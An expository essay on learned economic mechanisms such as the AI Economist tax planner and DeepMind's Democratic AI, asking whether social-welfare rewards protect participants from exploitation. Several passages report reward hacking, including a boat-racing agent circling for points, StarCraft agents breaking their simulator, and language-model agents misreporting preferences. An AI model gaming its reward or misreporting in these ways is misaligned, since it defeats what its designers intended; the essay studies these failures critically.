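# Social-Welfare Rewards as a Safeguard Against Exploitation by Learned Mechanisms

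## What learned mechanisms are and how they can exploit participants

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people do or report into an outcome. An auction turns bids into a sale and a price, and a school-admissions procedure turns parents' ranked lists into places. For most of history people wrote such rules by hand, but over the past decade researchers have also begun to train them. A computer program proposes taxes, payments or rankings, records how people or artificial agents respond, and adjusts its proposals to raise a numerical score. The program is the planner, the people or agents whose payoffs depend on its rules are the participants, and the rules it arrives at are a learned mechanism.

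A planner can score well while the participants do badly. For example, a planner scored on revenue can raise its score by overcharging customers who have nowhere else to go. One proposed safeguard is to score the planner on a mix of goals chosen by experts in the field, such as the participants' total income and the equality among them. Whether this protects participants depends on how mechanisms work and where participants' losses come from.

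### Rules for people with aims of their own

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to rules that would produce it. Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory. The usual first example, given in *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019), is a parent who wants to divide a cake between two children, Bob and Alice, so that each thinks they have at least half. The parent cannot just cut it down the middle, because the children do not see the cake as the adult does. Instead, the parent has Bob cut the cake and lets Alice choose a piece. Bob expects Alice to take whichever piece looks bigger to her, so he cuts two pieces that he values equally. Alice takes the one she prefers, and both think they have at least half.

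The parent faces two difficulties that recur throughout the subject. The parent does not know what the children value, and each child wants as much cake as possible, regardless of fairness. Rules are incentive compatible if they achieve the designer's goal even though the participants pursue their own goals.

Bob can exploit even this mechanism if he knows that Alice cares only about the icing. He can put slightly more than half of the icing on a thin slice and keep the rest of the cake. Alice still gets more than half by her own standard, so the parent's guarantee holds, but Bob gets nearly all of the gain that their different tastes made possible.

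A good goal also achieves little without good rules. In Maskin's lecture, an energy authority has to choose one fuel for two consumers and wants one that both rank first or second. Oil is the right choice if the consumers care mostly about the present, and gas if they care mostly about the future, but only the consumers know which is the case. If the authority asks them, Alice always says "future" because she prefers gas to oil either way, and Bob always says "present" because he prefers oil to gas either way. The authority then tosses a coin and gets the right fuel half the time. Maskin keeps the authority's goal but changes the rules. Each consumer picks one of two options, and each of the four combinations has a fuel attached, arranged so that the consumers' selfish choices lead to oil when oil is right and to gas when gas is right. He predicts those choices with a Nash equilibrium, a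 set of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

### Training a planner while participants adapt to it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. The robot learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A planner's actions are themselves rules, such as a tax rate or a position in a ranking, and its reward is whatever the designers decide to measure. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the planner observes where the agents are and how resources are distributed, but not the agents' skills or preferences. The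 planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' returns.

Participants change their behavior when a mechanism's rules change. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a survey by a group largely from Google DeepMind, describes a planner that could pay or fine the players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. The planner first learned to pay for cooperation. As cooperation spread, the payments became expensive, and the planner switched to fining defection.

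That case ended well, but learning on both sides at once is often unstable. If planner and participants change at similar speeds, the planner's rules fit behaviour that has already changed. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because each steps aside for the other. The usual remedy is to train in nested loops, as *The Good Shepherd* (2022) does. The planner holds its rules fixed while a batch of participants learns how best to respond. It then scores the result, adjusts the rules a little and repeats the process, learning over many rounds which rules lead to good responses.

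Nesting makes training more stable, but the problem still differs from an ordinary search for the best policy. A single learner with a fixed reward can work toward an optimum. With several participants, each one's best response depends on what the others do, so a set of rules induces "an equilibrium rather than an optimum" (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). The same rules can have several equilibria. For example, the users of a shared fishery may settle into either restraint or overfishing under identical rules, and a planner that saw only restraint in training will overestimate how well its rules work.

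The nested arrangement also gives the planner a privilege, since it commits first and the participants respond. Garrido-Merchán measures what this is worth in a small game between a leader and a follower:

| Leader's action | Follower's action | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 2 | 1 |
| first | second | 4 | 0 |
| second | first | 1 | 0 |
| second | second | 3 | 1 |

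If both move at once, the leader plays its first action, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower responds with its own first action, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader instead commits openly to tossing a fair coin between its two actions, the follower expects 0.5 from either of its own actions. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader averages 3.5. Commitment therefore raises the leader's payoff by 1.5 and halves the follower's, from 1 to 0.5. The follower made no mistake, but lost because of its position in the game.

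Training on real people is also slow and expensive, so researchers build simulated participants, either by fitting a model to records of human play or by estimating what people want and assuming that they pursue it. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that both kinds can predict behaviour poorly outside the conditions that produced the data. They also describe a circular problem that is hard to solve, because designers need a good model of people to learn a good mechanism, but need people's behaviour under that mechanism to build the model.

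### What "welfare" adds up to

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) make the fullest general case for putting welfare into the objective in their position paper, *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. They argue that a learning system in a social setting always allocates something scarce, whether loans, school places or correct predictions, so its designers should state openly how much each person's benefit counts. Maximising average accuracy already implies such a choice, because it gives every correct prediction the same value, whoever receives it.

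A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's payoffs into one number. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the payoffs. The sum, u₁ + u₂ + …, treats a point as a point whoever gets it. The weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, lets the designers count some people's points for more. The product, u₁ × u₂ × …, rewards proportional gains, so that doubling the smallest payoff is worth exactly as much as doubling the largest. The worst-off criterion looks only at the lowest payoff. Suppose a planner can choose among three sets of rules for three people:

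| | Ana | Ben | Caro | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules A | 12 | 5 | 1 | **18** | 60 | 1 |
| Rules B | 8 | 5 | 3 | 16 | **120** | 3 |
| Rules C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

Each formula picks a different winner, and the weighted sum can pick any of them, depending on the weights. If everyone's points count once, A wins. If Caro's count three times, B wins with 22 against 20 for each of the others, and if they count six times, C wins with 32 against 31 for B. Rosenfeld and Xu also give a formula that takes the average payoff and subtracts λ times the variance, a measure of how far payoffs spread around the average. Under this formula, A wins when λ is below about 0.04, B wins when it is between that and about 0.32, and C wins when it is higher, but the payoffs don't determine which λ is right.

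These are ordinary disagreements about fairness, but the criterion used to reward a planner also determines whose payoffs it can gain by reducing. A planner rewarded for the sum of payoffs can switch from rules C to rules A, which takes three of Caro's four points but raises the total by six. A planner rewarded for the product would not gain from that switch, but it would gain from switching from C to B, which takes one point from Caro. Rewarding the worst-off participant's payoff prevents both switches but leaves Ben unprotected, since his payoff under rules B could fall from 5 to 3 without changing the reward. The sum also fails to protect the follower in Garrido-Merchán's game. If the leader committed to its second action, the follower would respond with its own second action, and they would get 3 and 1. The coin toss gives them 3.5 and 0.5, which also totals 4, so a planner that maximises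 the total gains nothing by choosing the outcome that leaves the follower unharmed.

### Who exploits whom

Exploitation here means gaining score or payoff at a participant's expense by using a weakness in behaviour, position or rules that the designers did not mean to leave open. It can run in three directions, and changing the planner's reward does not affect them equally.

The planner can exploit the participants, much as some businesses exploit their customers. Rosenfeld and Xu cite platforms that hold people's time by driving overuse instead of offering more value. They also cite the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who described markets in which firms profit from customers' psychological weaknesses. A planner can do something similar without a commercial motive, even when its reward consists entirely of participants' results. Dharna and colleagues describe a training scheme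 called PAIRED, in which one program designs tasks for two learners and is rewarded with the difference between their scores. The inventors meant this to produce tasks that were hard but solvable. In a trial with simulated robots, the task designer appeared to tell the two learners apart, and it made things hard for one and easy for the other. The researchers never fully established how it recognised them.

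Participants can also game the mechanism, which means satisfying its rules while defeating their purpose. Tacchetti and colleagues mention simulated taxpayers that learned to shift income between tax years. Rosenfeld and Xu show that participants can also game the welfare function itself. Suppose a system gives its most accurate predictions to the users who value accuracy most. Only the users know how much they value it, and every user wants good predictions, so they exaggerate. The system then maximises welfare calculated from the exaggerated values instead of the real ones. Tacchetti and colleagues also note that people who know a planner will learn from their behaviour may change that behaviour to influence the rules it learns.

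Finally, participants can exploit one another through the mechanism without the planner taking part. The best-documented case is Boston's old procedure for assigning children to public schools. Each school first filled its seats with children who had listed it first, then considered those who had listed it second. A family that truthfully listed a popular school first and missed out could find its second choice already full, while a more strategic family could list a safer school first and get in. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found both kinds of family in the city's records. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) proved that sincere students lose priority to sophisticated ones in such a system. Boston had not intended to favour strategic parents, and in July 2005 its School Committee voted for a truthful procedure,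 in which no family can gain by misreporting its preferences.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents built on language models misreported their preferences extensively under the Boston procedure when it served their interests, and that truthful procedures worked even better with them than with people. A mechanism that has worked because its users were honest or inattentive may therefore stop working when software agents fill in the forms.

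### The proposal at its strongest

Objective engineering is the attempt to secure good behaviour by choosing the reward carefully. The argument for it is roughly that nobody has to foresee each harmful trick or write a rule against it, which is useful because a list of forbidden tricks is never complete. Suppose a planner can gain 5 points of revenue through a trick that reduces a participant's welfare by 8 points. If the reward is revenue alone, the planner learns the trick. If the reward also includes the participant's welfare, the trick scores minus 3, so training steers the planner away from it.

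A plain sum of everyone's welfare deters only exploitation that destroys value. A trick that gains 10 and takes 8 from a participant still raises the sum by 2. The more serious version of the proposal therefore uses a composite social-welfare reward, which combines several measures of how participants fare, such as total income and equality. If the participant's loss counts one and a half times, the same trick scores minus 2, so the reward discourages it. Domain experts help decide which harms matter, how to measure them and how heavily to weigh them, which a programmer is likely to miss. A well-chosen reward can in principle also influence how participants behave. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) argues that designers should build AI systems as economic mechanisms, with payments that make each agent bear the harm it does to others. Its method first estimates the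 smallest payments that bring about the desired actions, then uses them to steer the system. Under the paper's conditions, the average shortfall from the best attainable welfare shrinks towards zero over time.

The obvious worry is reward hacking, in which a program scores highly on the reward as written but fails at what its designers meant the reward to measure. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, whose designers rewarded points because they assumed points would track winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over the same three targets, and it scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward, as in CoastRunners, from flaws in the environment, where the reward is sensible but a bug or omission lets the program get around the task. When researchers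 close one loophole, programs tend to find another. In a StarCraft combat exercise that rewarded damage, programs let enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again, and after the researchers fixed this, the programs broke the simulator. Garrido-Merchán identifies reward hacking with the failure of incentive compatibility, so that a reward agents game is a badly designed mechanism.

A composite reward makes some hacks harder, because a trick that raises one component may lower another. But each component is still a proxy, with income standing in for wellbeing and a low spread of incomes for fairness. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that designers may choose the wrong welfare function, choose the right one but fail to optimise it, or optimise it and discover that they had misunderstood how people behave. They add that welfare is hard to measure and that most studies still combine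 real data with simulated behaviour. They also see a role for audits, disclosure and licensing, rather than treating the objective as sufficient.

Tacchetti and colleagues also raise political difficulties. Somebody has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them, and a simple majority vote can override a minority's interests. The planner is usually a neural network, and its designers struggle to explain its decisions to the people subject to them. Bringing in experts or voters does not solve the problem of strategic reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that people who supply feedback for training may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that schemes to keep them honest can make the final policy worse.

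The most serious difficulty for this proposal, among those Tacchetti and colleagues concede, is that nothing guarantees a learned mechanism will hold up against strategic participants. They think it may well be possible to train a participant to disrupt one. The welfare terms are part of the planner's reward, and the participants keep their own rewards. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) shows how little a shared goal binds individuals in a setting without a planner. All the players there use learning rules that lead the group to the highest total payoff, and each player relies only on its own actions and payoffs. The paper proves that for every such rule there is a game in which some player gains by switching to a different one. In the game used for the proof, that player gets 0.5 at the best outcome for the group and 0.8 after switching.

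None of this settles whether the safeguard is worth having, because an imperfect safeguard can still be useful. The proposal claims that adding welfare terms to the reward reduces exploitation, and the clearest way to test this is to compare the same planner with the same participants under different rewards. If exploitation falls when the welfare terms are added, the change in reward caused the reduction. Often, though, designers have also restricted what the planner may do or imposed a constraint, which is a condition the mechanism must satisfy even if doing so lowers its score. The protection may then come from those limits rather than from the reward.

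The proposal fails in a given case if the planner earns a high welfare score while some participant loses through an unintended weakness, or if participants can still profit by gaming the rules or each other. It also fails if the protection works for simulated participants but not for real ones, or if the planner avoids exploiting anyone by leaving everybody poor. A low payoff is not by itself a failure, since a redistributive tax deliberately takes money from somebody.

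## The AI Economist: taxes learned under a reward for equality and productivity

The AI Economist is a program, or planner, that learns income-tax rates by trial and error in a simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues, a team from Salesforce Research and Harvard University, described it in *The AI Economist* (2020) and *The AI Economist* (2021). In the 2020 paper, they rewarded the planner for equality multiplied by productivity, measured as total income, and tried one learned tax schedule on paid human players. In the 2021 paper, they added a second welfare reward, larger groups of agents and a stronger rival tax. Participants were free to look for ways around the tax, so the project tests their behaviour as well as the planner's.

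### A small economy with an income tax

The simulated economy, called Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid map on which four or ten agents collect wood and stone, sell them to one another for coins, and build houses. A house uses up one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which never changes. Every action also costs labour. Building a house costs 2.1 units of labour, while moving a step or gathering a unit of material costs 0.21. An agent's payoff, or utility, is

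u = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

where C is the number of coins it holds and L is the labour it has done so far. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra coin adds a little less utility than the one before.

In runs without taxes, the agents divided up the work without being programmed to. Those with low building skill gathered and sold materials, and those with high skill bought materials and built. This untaxed economy produced more coins than any of the taxed ones and distributed them least equally.

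A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A marginal rate applies only to the part of an income that falls inside its bracket. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among all agents, so an agent that paid less than the average receives more than it paid. The planner observes market prices and the agents' coins and past incomes, but not their skills.

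These rules limit what the planner can do to any agent, whatever its reward. It must apply the same tax schedule to everyone, it cannot keep the revenue, and agents can stop working in response to the rates. But with so few agents, a shared schedule can still single one out. In the four-agent economy, only the most skilled agent earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins, so the rate there affected that agent alone.

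### Two ways to score the planner

One reward multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the agents hold. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that adds up the gaps between people:

Gini = (sum of |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × N × total coins)

equality = 1 − Gini × N / (N − 1)

N is the number of agents. The factor N / (N − 1) rescales equality to be 1 when everyone holds the same amount and 0 when one agent holds everything. Both parts use the coins agents hold after tax and redistribution.

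The other reward is a weighted sum of utilities, with weights proportional to 1/C and scaled to add up to 1. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, although a classical utilitarian would weight everyone equally. Here, the utility of an agent with 20 coins gets five times the weight of the utility of an agent with 100.

In both cases, the planner's reward at each step is the change in the welfare measure since the previous step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the welfare at the end of the run.

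Utility subtracts labour, whereas the product of equality and productivity counts only coins. This difference matters for exploitation because two tax schedules that leave everyone with the same coins get the same product, even if the agents work twice as hard under one of them. Rewards that omit something participants care about generally have this problem.

### Training agents and planner together

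The AI Economist updates the agents and the planner in the same training rounds instead of in nested loops, which makes learning fragile. An untrained agent wanders, loses utility by working and earns almost nothing, so it may learn that the best policy is to stand still. An untrained planner makes this worse by setting random tax rates, some so close to 100% that even skilled building earns little after tax.

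Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by using curricula, training schedules that start with an easier version of the task. In the first phase, the agents learn without taxes while the penalty for labour rises gradually to its full level. The second phase lasts a billion steps and introduces taxes, with rates capped at 10% at first and the cap rising to 100% early in the phase.

They also used entropy regularisation, which gives a policy a bonus during training for its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. This encourages the policy to keep trying different actions. They set the planner's bonus high at first so that it produced highly varied tax rates, and the agents learned how to respond to many schedules before the planner began to favour any of them. In each round of training, the agents received 40 updates and the planner received 4.

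This staging matters for exploitation as well as stability. Taxes optimised against agents that have not yet learned to avoid them will seem to work better than they do. Here the agents had learned to respond to taxes before the planner's rates settled, and they kept learning afterwards.

### Where the learned taxes beat the textbook

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at an income z in a simplified economy where each person makes a single decision, how much to work:

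rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the average weight the welfare measure gives to people who earn more than z. The number a measures how many people earn around z relative to how many earn more. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly incomes respond when people keep a larger share of what they earn. For example, if G is 0.4 and a is 2, the formula gives a rate of 26% when e is 0.87 and 9% when e is 3.

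The team first trained the planner in an economy that meets the assumptions of Saez's formula, with 100 agents that each choose their hours once. The learned schedule closely matched the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training method can find a known optimum. It is a weak test for exploitation, because an agent in that economy has no second year to move income into, and its best choice does not depend on what the others do.

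In Gather-Trade-Build, where agents trade and the years follow one another, the learned taxes scored higher than the Saez tax under both rewards:

| Planner's reward | Gain over Saez, four agents | Gain over Saez, ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | about 8% | about 2% |
| Equality × productivity | about 12% | 8.6% |

These are averages over ten training runs from different random starting points, and all the differences are statistically significant. The planner also scored highest on four other maps, where water separated the agents into a rich half and a poor half, although on one of them its lead over a version of the US federal tax schedule could have been due to chance. The 2020 version reported a larger gain over Saez, 16%, but its Saez tax used an elasticity estimated from the agents' behaviour. The smaller 2021 gains are a fairer comparison because the team searched for the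 elasticity that gave the Saez tax its best score.

That search also helps explain why the formula fell short. A standard regression on the agents' incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez tax worked best with a value of about 3. Much of the gap comes from trade, which the formula leaves out. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled agent built less and bought fewer materials. The price of materials fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes were far below that bracket. A planner that learns from the whole economy can take this harm into account if the simulation includes the market and the reward counts the agents who lose income.

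With four agents, the learned schedule moved 46% more wealth from the most skilled agent to the others than the rival taxes did, and it raised equality by at least 9%. Its rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues could not explain this pattern intuitively. The schedule also depended on where the agents started. On the divided maps, when the two most skilled agents started on the rich side, the planner trained on equality times productivity taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84.

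The results show that a trained planner can raise a welfare score further than a well-known formula can. But both of the planner's rewards were welfare rewards, so the results don't show that the welfare terms reduced exploitation. The same planner was never trained to maximize something like revenue for comparison, so the single tax schedule and the equal rebates may have protected the agents as much as the reward did.

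### Income moved between tax years

The agents with high incomes found a way to pay less tax without earning less. They alternated between years of high and low income, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates.

An example with invented rates shows why this works. Suppose the tax takes 50% of income up to 160 coins and 10% of anything above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins a year, or 160 in total. If it earns 310 coins in one year and 10 in the next, it pays 95 and then 5, or 100 in total. Its total income is the same, but it saves 60 coins in tax. Since the simulation shares out the revenue equally, in a group of four each of the other agents loses 15 coins in rebates.

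If the two rates are swapped, so that the tax takes 10% of the first 160 coins and 50% of anything above that, alternating earnings raises the total tax over two years to 92 coins, compared with 32 for steady earnings. This fits what the team observed. In the 2020 version, agents shifted income under both the Saez tax and the learned tax, which had lower rates on some high incomes than on some lower ones. In the 2021 version, they shifted income under the learned tax but not under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income throughout.

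The agents avoided tax without being programmed to, because their own rewards depended on the coins they kept. The planner's reward for equality did not change that incentive.

The contrast with the federal schedule shows that the weakness comes from the shape of the rates. A designer could therefore remove it without a better measure of welfare, for example by requiring that marginal rates never fall as income rises, or by taxing each agent's average income over several years.

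Even with this gaming, the learned schedule scored higher on welfare than the federal one. The planner had trained against agents that shifted their income, so its score already included the resulting loss. Under this kind of reward, tax avoidance is a loss that gains elsewhere can offset, so the planner will leave a loophole open whenever closing it would lower welfare overall. That can be sensible, since a tax nobody avoids may still be a poor tax. But it gives no assurance to the participants who lose from the avoidance. The team measured how much tax the agents saved compared with earning the same total evenly, but that figure does not measure how much better off low earners would have been if the loophole had been closed.

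The simulation also gave the agents few other ways to avoid tax. It calculated income directly from the change in an agent's coins, so agents could not under-report it. They also could not leave the economy or hide money abroad. Real taxpayers can do all three, and a planner trained in Gather-Trade-Build would have learned nothing about them.

### A higher score with a poorer worker

A planner can also raise the product of equality and productivity while making the poorest participant much poorer. The following figures illustrate the formula and are not results from the simulation. Four agents hold these amounts of coins under two possible tax schedules:

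| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Schedule B | 40 | 38 | 38 | 4 | 120 | 0.7 | **84** |

Under schedule A, three pairs of agents are 80 coins apart and the agents in the other pairs have equal amounts. The formula counts each pair twice, so the gaps add up to 480. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 160 gives a Gini index of 0.375. Equality is 1 minus 4/3 of that index, or 0.5. Under schedule B, the gaps add up to 216, the Gini index is 0.225 and equality is 0.7. Moving from A to B raises the planner's score by 4 points, while agent 4 loses four fifths of its coins and the economy's total falls by a quarter.

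Multiplying out the formula makes the reason plain. For four agents ranked by wealth, equality times productivity is the same as

2 × (poorest) + 4/3 × (second poorest) + 2/3 × (second richest) + 0 × (richest)

The richest agent's coins have zero weight, so its loss of 60 coins leaves the score unchanged. The poorest agent's coins have the most weight, and its loss of 16 coins lowers the score by 32 points. But the two middle agents gain 18 coins each, which adds 24 and 12 points, or 36 in total.

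The weights fall steadily from the poorest agent to the richest, so simply moving a coin from a poorer agent to a richer one always lowers the score. But this protection for poorer agents weakens as the population grows. The poorest agent carries half of the total weight in a group of four, a fifth in a group of ten and 0.2% in a group of a thousand, so in a large population small gains for many people can easily outweigh the ruin of one.

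The same change would lower the utilitarian reward. If all the agents work the same amount under both schedules, so that labour can be left out, the weighted utility falls from 13.7 under schedule A to 6.7 under schedule B, because an agent with only 4 coins receives most of the weight. But this measure has its own weakness, since it can also fall when a rich agent gains and nobody loses. If three agents hold 20 coins each and the fourth goes from 200 coins to 400, the score drops slightly, from 13.8 to 13.7, because the fourth agent's weight shrinks as it gets richer. A planner with this reward could therefore gain by discouraging a very productive agent from earning, even if no other agent received a coin.

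Taxes could produce something like schedule B by reducing what agents earn in the market. Impoverishing someone through the tax itself is hard because rebates are equal, so the poorest agent usually receives more than it pays. But the least skilled agents live by selling materials to the most skilled one, and their incomes fell when a higher tax made it buy less. The reward formula permits this harm, but in the runs that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2020, the planner found policies that earned more reward, and the less skilled agents ended up with more coins than under any of the rival taxes.

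### The tax schedule meets human players

The 2020 version also tested learned taxes on people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a five-minute building game once under each of four tax systems, in random order. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their utility in the game. The average payment was $11.26 for about half an hour.

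To make the game playable for people, the researchers removed trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and made moving and gathering free. The players faced one fixed tax schedule, nicknamed the "Camelback" for its shape, instead of a planner that adjusted its rates from year to year. The researchers had picked this schedule from several learned ones that did at least as well as the rival taxes in simulation. They did not retrain it, but they divided the income bracket cutoffs by three because people produced less than the trained agents.

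In simulation, the learned schedule clearly beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, the measure the planner was trained to maximise. In a first batch of sessions with 58 human players, it did about as well as the Saez and federal taxes on that measure, and significantly better than no tax. In a second batch, it significantly beat all three alternatives, but on a different measure, utility weighted towards the poor.

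The team also dropped 14 of the 125 games because the players together earned fewer than 1,000 coins, usually a sign of a lost connection or an inactive player. This exclusion is reasonable, but the taxes were also meant to affect total earnings, so the rule could have removed some games in which the taxes failed.

Human players often blocked others from reaching wood and stone, and some trapped their rivals in corners. The trained agents did not learn to do this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people blocked each other partly because they could not trade, and so had less to gain from a neighbour's success. They also suspect that many people expect fencing off resources to be a good strategy.

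An income tax can do little about such behaviour. It can reduce what a player gains by hoarding, but it cannot open a blocked path, and the problem had never appeared in the planner's training. Training the planner on models of real people, as the later Democratic AI project did, might at least have exposed it to the problem beforehand. A different game rule, such as one that let players pass through one another, would have helped the trapped players directly.

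### Later planners and what they measured

The same research group soon applied the method to the Covid-19 pandemic. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) simulated the US federal government as planner and the 50 states and Washington, D.C., as participants. The states chose how strictly to close businesses, the federal government chose how much to pay in subsidies, and each was rewarded for a mix of fewer deaths and higher economic output. The planner used a simple formula instead of a large neural network so that people could see which facts drove its decisions. Its policies still performed well when the simulation over- or underestimated infection rates. Robustness to errors in the disease model is useful, but it does not imply robustness to states that look for ways to collect subsidies without doing what the subsidies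 are for. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that few theoretical guarantees exist for finding exact equilibria in such two-level problems, and that their welfare measures are stylised.

Later work has mostly tried to make the planner more efficient or the participants more lifelike. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* uses the AI Economist's four-agent economy with a planner that infers each agent's hidden traits from its behaviour. The planner matched the productivity of a standard learning method and achieved noticeably higher equality. The tax experiment measures equality, productivity, their product and the accuracy of the planner's predictions, but does not test for exploitation. Such a test would be especially useful for this planner because it can infer skills, which gives it more power over the participants and gives skilled participants a reason to hide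 their skills. The original AI Economist could not observe skills, which limited how precisely it could target anyone.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li et al., 2025) replaced both the planner and the taxpayers with a language model. One hundred simulated workers were each given a short biography based on US census data, such as a 32-year-old founder who resents high taxes, and chose how many hours to work. The planner read a summary of past results and proposed changes to the tax brackets. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses language models in place of taxpayers that follow fixed rules.

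In the version of the LLM Economist with seven tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93% over the actual US schedule, while a Saez-style schedule, tuned by searching around the planner's solution, raised it by 114%. The tuned schedule also did better in a version with three brackets. The planner was 10 to 35% behind in these direct comparisons, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement over Saez. The experiments also don't test for tax gaming. The underlying model assumes that each worker's best response is a steady amount of labour, which excludes the year-to-year shifting that the AI Economist's agents discovered.

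Exploitation did appear in another of the paper's experiments, in which the workers elected the planner from among themselves. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and held their own utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's stayed about 25% lower. The winning majority could set taxes, and nothing in the voting rule protected the third worker. Karten and colleagues found the problem by looking at each worker separately, since a high total utility would not have revealed it.

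*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a tax planner by Mi and colleagues (2025) that handles 1,000 simulated households and, within its simulation, achieves four times the output per person of the Saez tax. Its exploitability fell steadily during training. In this literature, exploitability means only the amount a participant could still gain by switching to its best available strategy. A low value means that the participants have more or less finished adapting. They may have settled on an effective way to avoid tax, and a household with no good options would also have low exploitability.

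Language models have also served as welfare allocators outside taxation. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model assigns tasks one at a time to twelve smaller language models of very different ability. Each task represents an opportunity to work. The allocator's score is (1 − Gini) × return on investment, where the Gini index measures how unevenly it distributed the tasks, and the return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. This formula is close to the AI Economist's. Shi and colleagues multiplied the two parts so that an allocator could not score well by sacrificing one of them completely.

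In their tests, a simple rule that sent tasks only to the recipients with the best returns scored 31.2, while the best of the 20 language models scored 30.1. Even random assignment beat 15 of the models. The best-returns rule had a fairness of just 0.25, the value that results when three of the twelve recipients share all the work equally and the other nine get none, but its high efficiency made up for almost all of this in the product. A rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored higher still, at 36.5, so the score doesn't favour inequality as such. But an allocator that had discovered only the efficient rule would score above every language model, and nothing in that score would show that most recipients had been shut out.

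The experiment could not show whether recipients would game an allocator. To save computing costs, the researchers had worked out every recipient's answer to every task in advance, so no recipient could adapt its behaviour to win more work. Some might have succeeded, because several of the strongest models relied heavily on the ability ratings they received at the start, even when a recipient's actual results were mediocre. A recipient that could inflate its rating would have benefited. The allocators also responded to pressure. When the researchers added a threat of penalties for inequality to the instructions, fairness rose by 0.08 on average among the ten models they tried, and efficiency usually fell. The recipients had no way to apply pressure of their own.

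## Democratic AI: redistribution learned from people's votes

Voting lets participants put pressure on a planner. In Democratic AI, a project at the AI company DeepMind, a planner learned to share out money in an investment game, and its reward was the number of votes it could expect from the players. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, chose this reward so that AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, would not have to pick a measure of welfare for everyone else. They also trained a second planner with the same reward but different simulated players, which helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the simulated players.

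### An investment game with one rich player

Four people play ten rounds together. In every round, one of them, the head player, receives 10 coins, and the three tail players each receive the same amount, which can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. These endowments stay fixed throughout the game, and chance decides who is the head player. Each player privately chooses how many coins to keep and how many to put into a public fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divides all of it among the players, so

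total earnings = endowments + 0.6 × contributions

The group earns the most when everyone contributes everything, however the mechanism divides the fund. But the division determines whether an individual gains by contributing. The team tested the learned mechanism against three hand-written rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed, so a tail player who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as a head player who gives 10 out of 10.

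With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, and tail players who contribute everything, a round ends like this:

| Rule | Head contributes all: head / each tail | Head contributes nothing: head / each tail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 / 6.4 | 12.4 / 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 / 3.2 | 10 / 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 / 6.4 | 10 / 3.2 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the head player earns more by contributing nothing, and the tail players then lose at least half their earnings. Under the libertarian rule, the head player gains by contributing but stays five times as rich as the others.

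Real players behaved much as these figures suggest. Their contributions fell over the rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute more, but the head player's contributions stayed flat when endowments were unequal.

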